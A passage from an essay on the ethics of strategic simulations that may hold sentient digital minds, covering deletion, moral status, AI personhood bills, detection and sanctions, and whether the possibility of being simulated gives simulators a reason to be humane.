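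The requirement not to cut lives short can't mean running the simulation for ever. Discussing the possible end of our own universe, Saad observes that some generation of conscious beings will presumably be the last in any case. An endless life could also be a harm. According to Ethics Unwrapped, Nathan Rourke's book *Mind Crime* (2025) treats the ability to die as a fundamental right that digital minds might lack. A normal lifespan, with the option of stopping earlier, seems a more sensible standard. A simulator that can't afford even that could store the minds instead. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that developers of today's most advanced AI systems might reasonably spend about 0.1% of their budget on storing those systems for possible revival. At that rate, a ministry with a $1 billion simulation budget would set aside $1 million.

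Others think painless deletion does no harm. Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because we are no longer there when it comes. The usual reply is that death harms people by taking away the good life they would otherwise have had. In *Reality+* (2022), David Chalmers imagines "Vulcans", who are conscious and have goals but never feel pleasure or pain, and argues that killing one for a trivial convenience would be wrong. His argument also counts against the Epicurean view. If he is right, a being can be a moral patient without being sentient, and someone running a simulation can't justify deleting a being just by showing that the deletion was painless. But people who believe that only feelings matter will reject his verdict on the Vulcans.

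Copying may change how serious it is to delete a simulated being. Schwitzgebel and Garza consider a being that splits into five, one of which dies ten minutes later, and think this is less of a tragedy than the death of a unique person. By this reasoning, deleting 10,000 copies of a simulated cabinet after a ten-minute meeting may be much less serious than deleting them after a year of war, when each copy has lived a year of its own. But copying doesn't make their suffering any less serious. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program contain twice as much experience as one.

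### When the model's status is unclear

Anders Sandberg, in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), proposes a principle of "assuming the most": treat an emulation as if it had the same mental properties as the original. A researcher with an emulated mouse would then follow the rules for real mice, and could give it a simulated painkiller with no side effects. This precaution is easy to take in many experiments, but whoever runs a strategic simulation often wants to study the distress, and suppressing fear would spoil a forecast of how frightened people behave.

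Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend creating only AIs whose moral status is clear, one way or the other. They point out that mistakes in either direction can do harm. If people wrongly conclude that a system isn't conscious, they may enslave and murder without knowing it, and if they wrongly conclude that it is, they may sacrifice real human interests for nothing. For example, a government that cautiously gave up a model that wasn't conscious might end up in a war the model would have helped it avoid.

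The policy would let a strategic simulator use demand curves and frequency tables. It would rule out richly detailed models whose consciousness is uncertain, which are the ones a ministry would most like to build. It might still permit an emulation that everyone agreed was conscious, but the ministry would then owe the emulation everything it owes a person.

### Whether a world like ours is good to create

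In his simulation paper, Bostrom considers whether advanced civilizations might all come to think it wrong to simulate their ancestors, because of the suffering this would cause. He replies that creating a human race isn't clearly immoral, since people tend to see humanity's existence as having great value. On this view, running a simulation might benefit the people in it.

But Bostrom is discussing simulations of a civilization's whole history, and a strategic simulation may contain only the worst part. If a ministry simulates the two weeks before a nuclear war 10,000 times, it creates the terror without the childhoods and friendships that make people glad humanity exists. Many philosophers also believe that it is wrong to create a miserable life but not wrong not to create a happy one. If they are right, the happy inhabitants of a simulated country can't make up for the miserable ones.

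A simulator could also create a better world than ours, and one who chose famine when plenty was available would have to justify that choice. But a gentler world gives less accurate forecasts of this one. Bostrom mentions a possible way around this, which he calls farfetched, in which simulators skip parts of people's lives and give them false memories of the missing time. A ministry that wanted to know how a population votes after a siege could skip the siege and insert memories of it. However, the memories might still be painful, the ministry would have to know what a siege is like to write them, and it would learn nothing about how people behave during one.

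The objection is much stronger for a simulation of ordinary life. If a finance ministry tested a pension reform by simulating forty peaceful years in a prosperous country, and then let the inhabitants grow old, most of them might be glad to have lived.

### Why moral agreement would not be enough

Bostrom argues that even if every civilization came to regard such simulations as wrong, this alone would not prevent them. Each civilization would also need a social structure able to enforce a ban, because otherwise any individual with enough computing power could ignore the consensus and run one.

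The harm a few violators can do depends on their computing power. Suppose 1,000 states and companies could each simulate 1,000 people, and all but one obey a ban. The ban then prevents 99.9% of the possible harm, and only 1,000 people remain at risk. If each instead had a planetary computer of the kind Bostrom describes, the one violator could create more people in a second than have ever lived. Partial compliance is therefore much more useful while computation is scarce than once it is abundant. Saad thinks civilizations would need central control or near-universal compliance to avoid creating intelligent simulated beings. If large simulations with conscious minds become feasible within the next century, he puts the chance that humans universally enforce a ban at about 5%.

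Bostrom and Shulman think that protective rules may have to cover mind crime, including harm that happens entirely within an AI's private thoughts. Society would then need to be able to govern any hardware that could house digital minds, including privately owned computers. They compare the task to child protection, because someone could create, imprison and kill a digital mind without anyone outside noticing. They offer these ideas tentatively and say it would be premature to call for government regulation, given how little anyone knows. They also oppose rules so burdensome that the most ethical countries or companies fall behind, and would prefer several of them to act together.

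### The norms and laws that exist

Existing norms are mostly proposals. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that directly aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. No government has adopted it. In 2025 Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas published five principles for research organisations. One of them allows the development of conscious AI only if it contributes significantly to understanding AI consciousness and preventing suffering, and only with safeguards. Simulating a rival cabinet to better forecast its decisions would not meet that condition. However, the principles bind only organisations that adopt them.

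The public seems to favour stricter rules. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey of American adults, 69% supported a ban on sentient AI, and 71% agreed that sentient AIs would deserve respect. It is unclear how much of the support for a ban came from compassion, because 63% also wanted to ban AI smarter than humans, which suggests that many respondents were simply afraid of the technology. The respondents also didn't have to give anything up, and they might answer differently if a general told them that a sentient model could prevent an invasion.

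Some American state legislatures have moved to deny AI systems legal standing. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) reports bills in 12 states since 2022. Idaho enacted a ban on AI personhood in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. Tennessee's bill passed the Senate 26 to 6 and the House 93 to 2, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill 94 to 2 in March 2026.

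The sponsors' main concerns have little to do with simulated suffering. In Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026), the Oklahoma sponsor, Cody Maynard, says AI should have no more rights than a hammer and companies must not be able to blame it for accidents. Ohio's sponsor has appealed to the doctrine that God made only humans in his image.

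Denying an AI legal personhood changes little for a simulator. AI systems had no rights under American law before these bans, and a being can have some legal protection without being a legal person, as dogs do under cruelty laws. Some newer bills go further and declare that AI isn't sentient. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* would do so "for all purposes under State law". The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI broadly enough to include software "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", which fairly describes a simulated cabinet. Under such a law, a court could hardly punish anyone for making a program suffer. Neither bill was among the four enacted bans that AI Frontiers listed in September 2026.

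These laws could also discourage people from investigating. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) compares them to a 1996 American law that barred the Centers for Disease Control from using funds to promote gun control. That law didn't forbid research on gun violence, but funding for it fell by 96% and stayed low for 24 years. The article acknowledges that the AI bills work differently, since they don't restrict research money. Still, a company that would rather not know whether its model is sentient could cite a statute declaring that it isn't.

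The Regulatory Review also objects that none of the bills includes an expiry date or a scientific review, although the median estimate in a survey of 582 AI researchers was a 25% to 30% chance that AI will have some form of inner experience within a decade. For animal sentience, Britain instead set up a standing committee to advise Parliament as the science develops. Courts may yet overturn some of the American laws. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has challenged Utah's. Even if the laws survive, state laws do little to restrain national intelligence agencies and nothing to restrain foreign ones.

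### How much a bad reputation costs

Where the law is silent, other actors can still punish a simulator. Customers can leave, scientists can refuse to work for it and allies can stop sharing intelligence. Banks's civilizations exclude offenders from the best galactic company. For a simulator that cares only about consequences to itself, the strength of this threat is

expected sanction = chance of detection × penalty

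Detection has two parts here, because outsiders have to discover the simulation and then accept that the beings in it were sentient. In the ministry's first example, the sentient model was worth 20 units after it had paid for the extra computation. If it gives no weight to the beings' welfare and doesn't worry about being simulated itself, only an expected sanction above 20 will deter it. Some invented cases show how easily the sanction falls short:

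| Simulator | Chance that outsiders discover the runs | Chance that they accept the beings were sentient | Penalty they can impose | Expected sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company with outside auditors | 80% | 50% | 500 | 200 |
| Secretive ministry | 10% | 50% | 500 | 25 |
| Secretive ministry, experts divided | 10% | 10% | 500 | 5 |
| Dominant state acting openly | 100% | 50% | 10 | 5 |

An audited company would lose far more than it gained by putting sentient beings in its strategic simulations. A secretive ministry would be only just deterred, and it would go ahead if experts disagreed about whether the simulated beings were sentient. A dominant state wouldn't even have to hide what it was doing, because nobody could do much to punish it.

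Computation is unusually easy to hide. When Volkswagen cheated in emissions tests, outside researchers could still measure the fumes from its cars on the road, and the scandal cost the company more than €30 billion. A simulated famine gives off nothing similar for outsiders to measure. Saad stresses that large simulations might fit into a small space or run on computers that outsiders can't inspect. He is writing about malevolent actors, who want to cause suffering, but a ministry that merely tolerates suffering could hide it in the same way. He also notes that an actor strong enough to outcompete all others could commit such wrongs openly.

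Because people disagree about what is sentient, an offender who is exposed can still deny that the simulated beings felt anything. A leaked recording of a simulated minister begging for his life would shock people, but the ministry that ran the simulation could dismiss it as the output of an accurate model. Schwitzgebel and Garza warn that superficial features can mislead people, who may sympathise with a cute robot that has no experiences and ignore a conscious being without an appealing face or voice. An actor's reputation might therefore suffer more from a crying chatbot that feels nothing than from a program that feels pain without showing it.

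Reputation also does little to limit the number of victims. *W* rises with every run, but the penalty for 10,000 runs may be no greater than that for ten if the scandal is that sentient beings were used at all. A ministry that has decided to risk exposure has little reason to keep the ensemble small, unless larger projects are easier to detect.

Harsher penalties could in theory make up for a low chance of detection, since a 1% chance of losing 5,000 units is as bad on average as a 50% chance of losing 100. But a penalty can't exceed what other countries are able and willing to impose, and criminologists have generally found that certainty of punishment deters people better than severity. A severe penalty also gives the offender more reason to spend money on concealment.

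### Inspection, audits and whistleblowers

Inspectors could start by locating large computing sites. These sites need a great deal of electricity and cooling, so satellites and power records can help to find them, but can't show what they compute. From outside, a supercomputer simulating a cabinet meeting would look much like one forecasting the weather.

An auditor would therefore have to examine the programs, and would learn much more than whether anyone in them could suffer. A model of a rival cabinet might contain reports from a spy in that cabinet. A model of the ministry's own war plans would show which plans the ministry was considering. A rival who learned where either model fails could exploit the errors. Hiding a program's secrets while still letting inspectors check what it does is much harder than putting a cover over a warhead.

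Bostrom and Shulman suggest using a digital mind as the inspector. It would have full access to a private computer, report only whether it had found a crime, and then erase its memory of everything else. Its code could be public so that both sides could check how it worked. This would protect a great deal of secret information, but the owner would also have to prove that the inspector had seen every computer the owner used. Encryption could also hide a crime from the inspector. Computers can already process encrypted data without decrypting it, but current methods are far too slow for anything like a brain emulation. If the inspector is a moral patient, erasing its memory would need its own justification.

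The inspector would also need a test for sentience. Suppose that one program in 1,000 contains sentient beings, and that a test gives the right answer 99% of the time for both kinds of program. Among 1,000 programs, it would usually flag the one with sentient beings and about ten without. More than 90% of accusations based on the test would be false, and any accused government could point this out. A treaty could avoid some of these disputes by banning particular designs, such as whole-brain emulations, because inspectors would only have to identify the design, but the ban would not cover sentient programs of other kinds.

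Whistleblowers can reveal activity that satellites can't detect. Suppose each person on a secret project independently has a 0.1% chance per year of exposing it. A project with 200 staff has about an 86% chance of exposure within ten years, but a project with ten staff has about a 10% chance. Automation would therefore make secrets easier to keep, and an artificial superintelligence that ran its own simulations might have no human staff who could expose it.

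Governments can encourage insiders to come forward by protecting or paying them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives successful informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. An intelligence officer who went to a newspaper could expose spies and war plans along with the simulation. Reporting to a parliamentary committee with security clearance would keep those secrets safe, but the committee would belong to the state that benefits from the forecasts and might let the simulation continue.

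## The argument that simulators should be humane because they may be simulated

A secretive ministry that has nothing to fear from courts, journalists or allies might still fear whoever may be simulating it. If it is in a simulation, its simulators will decide whether to delete it, and they may have seen how it treats the people in its own simulations. This possible loss is *R*, the last term in the rule for weighing the simulator's gains and losses.

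### The simulation argument

Bostrom gave the best-known reason to take the possibility seriously. He calls a civilization "posthuman" once it has most of the technology that physics allows, and he calls a simulation of the entire mental history of a civilization like ours an "ancestor-simulation". Let *f*ₚ be the fraction of civilizations at our level that become posthuman, *f*ᵢ the fraction of those that want to run ancestor-simulations, and *N* the average number that each of these runs. The fraction of all people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is then

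*f*ₚ × *f*ᵢ × *N* / (*f*ₚ × *f*ᵢ × *N* + 1)

Suppose only 1% of civilizations become posthuman and only 1% of those are interested in running ancestor-simulations, but each interested one runs a million. That averages 100 simulations per civilization, so 100 out of every 101 people like us are simulated. Since interested civilizations could run far more than a million simulations each, Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilizations become posthuman, almost no posthuman civilizations run ancestor-simulations, or almost everyone like us lives in a simulation.

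He uses an indifference principle to get from this fraction to what someone should believe. If a fraction *x* of people with experiences like yours live in simulations, and you have no information about whether you are one of them, your confidence that you are should be *x*. He compares this to having a stretch of DNA with no noticeable effects. If 30% of people have it and you haven't taken a test, you should be 30% confident that you have it. He adds that if everyone bet according to the principle, most people would win.

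Bostrom suggests dividing belief roughly evenly among the three possibilities, which gives us about a one in three chance of being simulated. But he thinks that if we ran ancestor-simulations ourselves, that would be strong evidence against the first two. The argument is therefore strongest for actors who are able and willing to simulate people.

Bostrom then argues that everyone has a reason to behave ethically because they may be simulated. Simulated civilizations might run simulations too, so reality could have many levels above the basement level, which nobody simulates. If nobody can be sure of being at the basement level, everybody has to consider that their simulators may reward or punish them, perhaps on moral grounds. Even the basement civilization has this reason, because it doesn't know that it has no simulators. Its reason then adds to everyone else's, in what Bostrom calls a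 "truly virtuous circle".

The circle also requires each civilization to reward kindness in the people it simulates and to expect its own simulators to check that it does. If the basement civilization is so worried that it gives everyone it simulates a happy retirement, whatever they have done, those people have no selfish reason to be kind to anyone they simulate in turn. The circle may never start, though, because nobody has a selfish reason to judge others if nobody expects to be judged, and that outcome is as stable as the virtuous circle.

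### Rewards and good news

In Bostrom's version, the ministry's kindness causes its simulators to treat it better. Another version works even if nobody is watching the ministry. If the ministry decides to treat its simulated people well, this is some evidence that other simulators do the same, because many of them probably reason in similar ways. They may include the ministry's own simulators, who faced the same choice. The ministry's kindness is therefore some evidence that it will be treated well itself, although it does not cause that treatment.

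Philosophers disagree about whether this is a reason to be kind. According to causal decision theory, one should choose an act for what it would cause, so it is irrelevant that kindness would be encouraging news. According to evidential decision theory, one should choose the act that would be the best news, counting correlations as well as effects. Saad illustrates the difference with a voter who knows that her own vote won't change the result. She also knows that people like her will vote for the better candidate if and only if she does, and that their votes will probably decide the election. She should vote according to evidential decision theory, but according to causal decision theory she should use the time for something more useful.

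The standard test case is Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it predicted that you would turn down an extra $1,000. In a survey of philosophers that Saad cites, 39% favoured taking the extra money as well, which is the answer usually linked to causal decision theory, and about 31% favoured turning it down.

Saad applies evidential reasoning to simulations and calls the results "non-causal interventions". One of his examples is a "salvation simulation", in which minds like ours are safe from catastrophe but have misleading evidence that they are in danger. If we learned that our civilization would create vast numbers of these, the indifference principle would imply that we are probably in one and therefore safe. Even setting up a fund to pay for them later would be good news. "Doom simulations", whose inhabitants face catastrophe whatever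 they do, would be bad news for the same reason. Saad admits the idea is weird, but he expects weird conclusions in this area.

His reasoning gives a strategic simulator a selfish motive to worry about its own research. Suppose a ministry simulates the two weeks before a nuclear war 10,000 times, with sentient versions of both governments who believe they are real. If the crisis later happens, the ministry will be in the same position as 10,000 simulated ministries. By the indifference principle, it should be almost certain that it is one of them and that its world will end within two weeks. Saad lists simulating minds like ours in catastrophes as a mistake to avoid, and one of his remedies is to make the simulations unconscious. For someone who accepts evidential decision theory, this is a reason to keep simulations below the sentience threshold even if they don't care about the simulated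 people.

Someone who thinks causal decision theory is probably right might still do what evidential decision theory recommends. Suppose a ministry is 90% confident in causal decision theory and 10% confident in evidential decision theory. Treating simulated beings kindly would mean giving up 20 units of value under either theory. Kindness has no offsetting benefit under causal decision theory, but under evidential decision theory it is worth 1,000 units as evidence that the ministry's own simulators, if it has any, are kind. Weighting each theory by the ministry's confidence in it gives 0.1 × 1,000 − 20 = 80 units in favour of kindness. Philosophers call this reasoning the evidentialist's wager. Its weakness is that a theory can determine the choice simply by assigning enormous stakes, and Saad mentions alternatives that try to correct for this.

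### When kindness is in the simulator's interest

Both versions lead to the same test. Humane treatment is in a simulator's own interest if

*p* × *q* × *G* > *H*

Here *p* is the chance that the simulator lives in a simulation, *G* is what it would gain from being treated well, and *H* is what it would lose by treating its own simulated beings humanely. In the causal version, *q* is the chance that how the simulator is treated depends on how it behaves. In the evidential version, *q* is the probability that it is treated well if it is kind, minus the probability if it isn't. If those probabilities are 41% and 40%, *q* is 1%.

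Suppose two ministries each place a value of 10,000 units on surviving after their simulators have finished with them, and each would lose 20 units by treating the beings they simulate humanely.

| | *p* | *q* | *G* | Expected gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful ministry | 33% | 1% | 10,000 | 33 | 20 |
| Doubtful ministry | 10% | 0.1% | 10,000 | 1 | 20 |

If self-interest is all that matters to them, the hopeful ministry should be humane and the doubtful one shouldn't bother. Their whole disagreement comes from *p* and *q*, and nobody has the data to settle it. The simulation argument offers a way to think about *p*, but there is nothing comparable for *q*.

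The doubtful ministry would still do anything that required it to give up less than one unit. So it might store its simulated people instead of deleting them, but refuse to let them live on for fifty years because that would take far more computation.

Making *G* enormous does not by itself rescue the argument, which depends on whether kindness is more likely than cruelty to bring a reward, and by how much. If good treatment means a billion years in paradise, even a tiny *q* seems to be enough. But someone else could claim that simulators give the same reward to those who are cruel. Pascal's argument for believing in God has the same problem, since another god might reward unbelievers.

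### What carries over from mutual simulation

The selfish AI agents that Kovarik and colleagues describe cooperate because each suspects that it is in a simulation. They suspect this only because the simulations are nested, meaning that simulated agents see simulations too, so an agent that sees one can't tell whether it is real. If the two agents watched a single simulation whose inhabitants saw no simulation themselves, they would know that they were real, and each would betray the other.

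The two countries can each keep their medicine or send it to the other. Suppose their agents follow the rule "send it unless you have seen the other agent keep its stock". An agent that breaks the rule in the real world gets 4 instead of 3, a gain of 1. If it breaks the rule in a simulation, the agents watching stop cooperating, and its real country gets 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2. So sending the medicine is better if the chance of being in a simulation is more than one in three.

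Kovarik and colleagues compare this arrangement to a repeated game in which the deepest simulation is the first round and reality is the last. Their result supports part of Bostrom's argument, since the real agents, like his basement civilization, behave well only because they don't know they are real. The result doesn't depend on evidential decision theory, because a simulated agent's choice affects how the agents watching it act.

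But repeated play keeps people honest because the person they cheat today can refuse to cooperate tomorrow, and the victims of a one-way simulation can't retaliate. If a ministry simulates a besieged city, any punishment for starving the residents has to come from the ministry's own simulators, whose values and rules it doesn't know. The simulated agents in the paper also share a goal with their real counterparts, because both care only about what happens in the real world. Bostrom's argument instead relies on the ministry's self-interest.

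Kovarik and colleagues also stress that their agents can understand their situation fully. The agents know that the device runs simulations and are unsure only about which level they are on. Humans who learned that they were simulated would still have to find out who was simulating them and why. A ministry in that position could not use a known set of rules to work out how best to act.

One-way simulation is more like a pension scheme in which each generation of workers supports the previous one. The retired can't repay the workers, who contribute because they expect the next generation to support them. If everyone knew which generation would be the last, its members would have no selfish reason to pay. The generation before would then expect nothing and refuse to pay too, and so on back to the first generation.

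The same thing could happen to Bostrom's circle if everyone knew how many levels of simulation were possible. Suppose the limit is five levels, counting the basement. A civilization that sees four levels of simulation running inside its own computers knows that it is at the basement level and need not fear simulators. A civilization that sees three then knows that any simulators it has would be at the basement level, with no selfish reason to reward it for kindness. The same reasoning then applies to each further level in turn. Kovarik and colleagues' results face a similar difficulty in many games when the number of simulations has a known limit. Bostrom's circle therefore depends on the civilizations not knowing the limit, which keeps this reasoning from starting.

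Repeated games can also sustain extortion and mutual betrayal. By analogy, a hierarchy of simulators who punish kindness, and punish anyone who fails to punish it, would be as self-sustaining as a virtuous one.

### Simulators with other priorities

Even simulators who respond to what their simulated people do may not care about morality. Hanson (2001), in *How To Live In A Simulation*, guesses what simulators would want based on what people want from simulations now. He suspects most historical simulations would be for entertainment. If so, simulated people who want to survive should be dramatic, take part in pivotal events and keep any famous people around them interested, in case a simulator is playing one of them. They should also live more for today, since their world may end soon, and care less about others, since distant people may be crude fakes.

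Hanson allows that simulators might enjoy playing a moral God and reward people for living praiseworthy lives. But the simulated people would have to guess which morality such simulators hold. A ministry that followed his advice on drama might think a nuclear crisis safer than a dull treaty. If the hopeful ministry thinks there is a 1% chance that its simulators reward kindness and a 0.7% chance that they reward cruelty because it is exciting, its net *q* is 0.3%. Its expected gain from kindness then falls from 33 units to 10, which is less than it gives up by being kind.

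But an audience that enjoys watching a siege has no obvious reason to want the ministry to delete the survivors afterwards, since storing them would hardly affect the entertainment. Hanson's objection is therefore weaker against storing the survivors than against calling off the siege.

Researchers would have a different reason not to reward good behaviour. Greene (2018) points out in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* that changing a simulation can make it irrelevant to the question it was meant to answer. Someone studying the causes of the First World War would need many runs with varied starting points, and would learn little from runs in which the simulators intervened to save the archduke. If the ministry's simulators want to know how governments behave in a crisis, rescuing the kind ones would ruin their data.

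But the simulators could watch the ministry's whole career without interfering, then store the ministry if it had been kind and delete it if it hadn't. This would take some memory but wouldn't make the simulation less accurate. The ministry would see no sign of such a policy beforehand, so it can't infer from the lack of miracles that no reward is coming. It also has no evidence that one is coming. Greene compares the hope that our simulators will move us to a paradise to speculative theology.

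Strategic simulators may even want to know how the ministry treats those in its power. The forum post *Our Reality* proposes that an artificial superintelligence is simulating civilizations like ours to find out what superintelligences they tend to create, so that it can prepare for conflict or trade with them. Such a simulator might prefer to trade with civilizations that are kind to the weak. But it would reward the real civilization, if there is one, not the simulated ministry, so the reward would give the ministry a reason to be humane only if it cared about its real counterpart, as the AI agents in recursive joint simulation do.

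### What suffering suggests about our simulators

The post's own view of such simulators is bleaker. It counts the suffering around us as evidence that they are indifferent to it, because many people with moral concerns would refuse to create a world like ours. Suppose the ministry initially thinks that its simulators, if it has any, are equally likely to be caring or indifferent. It guesses that caring simulators would create a world with this much suffering 10% of the time, and indifferent ones 90% of the time. Once it takes the suffering into account, the chance that they are caring falls from 50% to

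(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 10%

If caring simulators are the only ones that reward kindness, *q* also falls to a fifth of its earlier value, and the hopeful ministry's expected gain drops from 33 units to about 7.

Caring simulators might allow suffering because they plan to compensate everyone in an afterlife, a possibility Saad includes among his salvation simulations. But this explanation would fit any amount of suffering, so it gives the ministry little reason to raise its estimate again. The post's theory could also be wrong. The post concedes that efficient simulations of this kind might contain no conscious observers, and one commenter points out that engineers don't simulate cars molecule by molecule. A superintelligence that only wanted to predict its rivals might not need to simulate people like us.

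The evidence from suffering also limits the evidential version of the argument, because the ministry's decision can't be evidence that past suffering didn't happen. At best, a decision to be kind is evidence that the ministry's own simulators will be kind in the future. Saad makes a similar point about catastrophes that would strike before anyone could build salvation simulations. A plan to build the simulations later doesn't protect us from those catastrophes, because if we survive long enough to build them, we have already escaped.

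### Reasons to think one isn't simulated

An actor could also stop worrying because it becomes confident that it isn't in a simulation, but direct observation can't justify that confidence. Greene notes that an experiment might reveal that we live in a simulation, but none could show that we don't, because a simulator could program any result.

Indirect evidence might be more persuasive. Bostrom suggests that simulating even one posthuman civilization could be prohibitively expensive, in which case our simulators would probably switch us off when we were about to become one. Imagine a civilization that is initially 90% confident that it lives in a simulation. It expects that 99% of simulated civilizations would be switched off within a thousand years of building planetary computers. If it is still there after a thousand years, its confidence should fall to

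(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1) = 8%

The fear of simulators could therefore fade in the civilizations able to create the most suffering, those with planetary computers. This assumes that their simulators would have limited computing power. If computing power is far more abundant in the simulators' world, a civilization's survival for a thousand years is much weaker evidence that it isn't simulated.

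Doubts about machine consciousness are less useful as an excuse for ignoring the argument. If software can't be conscious, a ministry's conscious officials can be sure that they aren't software, and they have little to fear from simulators. But then the people they simulate can't be conscious either, so the officials aren't hurting them. Officials can't consistently believe that their simulated people suffer and that software could never have experiences like their own. An artificial superintelligence might be less sure that it is outside a simulation, because it may not know whether it is conscious.

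The indifference principle may also be the wrong rule. Bostrom applies it only to people who have no information about whether they are simulated, and powerful actors may have some. Hanson considers whether simulators prefer to simulate pivotal people and events. If they do, a president in a nuclear crisis is more likely to be simulated than an ordinary person, and he would be too complacent if he relied on the probability for people in general.

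Saad discusses a more general problem. Some theories in physics predict that random fluctuations will produce vast numbers of short-lived brains, called Boltzmann brains, with experiences just like ours. If they outnumber both ordinary and simulated people, the indifference principle implies that we are probably Boltzmann brains. One response is to reject the principle, which would also undermine the simulation argument. But Saad points out that one could keep the principle except where its conclusion would destroy our reasons for trusting any evidence. If the conclusion that we are simulated wouldn't do that, the simulation argument survives.

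A commenter on *Our Reality* argues against asking where one is. If a ministry has many copies in one world, they all make the same decision and shape that world together. On this view, the ministry should ask how likely each possible world is and what its decision would do there, without giving a world extra weight for containing more copies. The ministry could then ignore the copies if it cared only about the real world.

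If a ministry cares about the simulated people for their own sake, its copies have the opposite effect. Tomasik (2016) argues in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* that if most of our copies are in simulations, our good deeds are repeated many times. Suppose the ministry exists once in reality and in a thousand simulations, and each copy is about to create 2,000 sentient people. A decision to spare them then spares about 2 million people instead of 2,000. This increases *W*, the weight the ministry gives to their welfare, even if it has no hope of reward.

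Tomasik also thinks that most simulations are probably short, because the computation needed for one long simulation could run many short ones. That weakens the self-interested argument, since a ministry that expects its world to end soon has less reason to try to earn a good reputation with its simulators. He uses the point to argue for more attention to helping others now, although he still roughly estimates that efforts to improve the far future are several orders of magnitude more valuable.

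### Kindness, abstention and the risk of shutdown

Neither Bostrom's argument nor the evidential one generally gives a simulator a reason to create nobody. A ministry that hopes its own simulators will be kind presumably doesn't wish that they had never created it. Its fear is a reason to treat its simulated people well, and if it does, *R* largely disappears from the rule for running them. The argument could therefore make a simulator more willing to cross the sentience threshold, provided it pays for humane treatment.

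The evidential version could favour creating more sentient beings than the forecast requires. Suppose the ministry runs its 10,000 simulations of nuclear war and then adds 90,000 in which the crisis passes and everyone lives happily. By the indifference principle, a simulated government in the crisis would have a 90% chance of being in a happy run. Saad considers offsetting catastrophic simulations in this way but finds it morally objectionable. The people in the 10,000 wars would still suffer. A simulator might also create copies of a rival to coerce the original, which would be unable to tell whether it was one of the copies.

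Greene's argument, by contrast, is a reason not to run simulations. He imagines a computer scientist, Margaret, who has written a program that can run millions of simulations of her past life. To stop simulations from multiplying without limit, the program switches off any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run it. Margaret must now decide whether to run the program. Running it is worth 1 to her if she is not simulated and −1 if she is, because she will be switched off. Not running it is worth 0.

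If Margaret runs the program, the original Margaret probably did too, since she had the same reasons. In that case there are millions of simulated Margarets, and she is almost certainly one of them. If she refuses, the original probably refused too, and there are no simulated Margarets. Under evidential decision theory, she should therefore not run it. Refusing is also evidence that she is not simulated, so Greene thinks rational people in her position should doubt the simulation hypothesis.

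Causal decision theory gives a less stable answer. It favours running the program if she currently thinks there is less than a 50% chance that doing so would get her switched off. But as she leans towards running it, she should become more confident that she is simulated, which makes running it look worse. As she leans against it, she becomes more confident that she is real, and running it looks better again. Some causal decision theorists conclude that their theory recommends neither option in cases like this. Greene finds it intuitively irrational to run the program.

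Unlike Margaret, we don't know that our simulators would switch us off, but Greene thinks our stakes are much higher than hers. He compares the decision to experiments at a particle collider. He argues that if physicists had found even a 0.001% chance that the collider would destroy the world, only extreme benefits could have justified using it. If a ministry would gain 30 units from a forecast and values its world's survival at a million units, a 0.003% chance of being switched off cancels the gain.

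Greene also warns against experiments that test whether we live in a simulation, because simulators who are studying history might have no use for a world whose people had found out they were simulated. Critics reply that simulators may be simulated too, or suspect that they are, and would then be very interested in what happens when a society makes this discovery. Such simulators might switch off societies that seemed unlikely to make it, so caution is as much a reason to run the experiments as to avoid them. The critics also doubt that the discovery would change much, since people would still face wars and pandemics, and many already believe that somebody created the world.

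Wondering whether we are simulated seems safer than testing it. *Don’t Fear The Simulators* (2019) argues that simulators should expect a realistic civilization to wonder this, just as they should expect it to develop science and religion. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) likewise argues that undeniable glitches could lead to a shutdown but philosophical speculation could not. But it also predicts that simulators will end most simulations once they have modelled either a global catastrophe or the arrival of superintelligence.

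These replies mostly concern what a simulated society learns and do less to answer Greene's worry about computing power. Even if a society of simulators is interesting to watch, the basement level has to supply the computation for every simulation inside it. If each ancestor-simulation ran a million more, and each of those ran another million, no computing budget would be large enough.

Most strategic simulations wouldn't create this problem. If a ministry simulates twenty ministers arguing for two weeks, it knows in advance roughly how much computation they need, and the simulated ministers have no time to build a supercomputer. Greene says that a machine simulating billions of euphoric agents would need only a bounded amount of computation, so his argument allows for kindness on a large scale. The danger would come from simulators who, like some of Banks's civilizations, let their worlds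 run indefinitely, so that the inhabitants become advanced enough to start their own simulations.

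## Using simulated copies to deter or threaten

The ministry in the previous section had to guess whether it had simulators and what they wanted. A simulator could instead tell a rival that it is running copies of the rival and will punish any that misbehave. A rival that can't rule out being one of the copies then has a selfish reason to behave, even if the simulator learns nothing from running them.

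### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

*Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (Elga 2004) gives the best-known example. Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which he knows never sends misleading messages. The Force has created a duplicate of him, Dup, in a replica of the base. Dup's experiences are always indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's, so Dup is reading the message too. If Dup surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him.

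Dr. Evil might reason that he is safe on the moon and doesn't care what happens to a duplicate. But Dup, who remembers the same evil career, would reason the same way and be wrong. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should be exactly 50% confident that he is Dup, and should surrender because his plans aren't worth the risk of torture.

To show why the figure is 50%, Elga imagines that researchers duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps. They also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads and no effect on the duplication. Elga makes three claims about what Al should believe when he wakes up:

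1. The probability of heads is 10%.
2. If Al learned that he was the original, the probability of heads would still be 10%.
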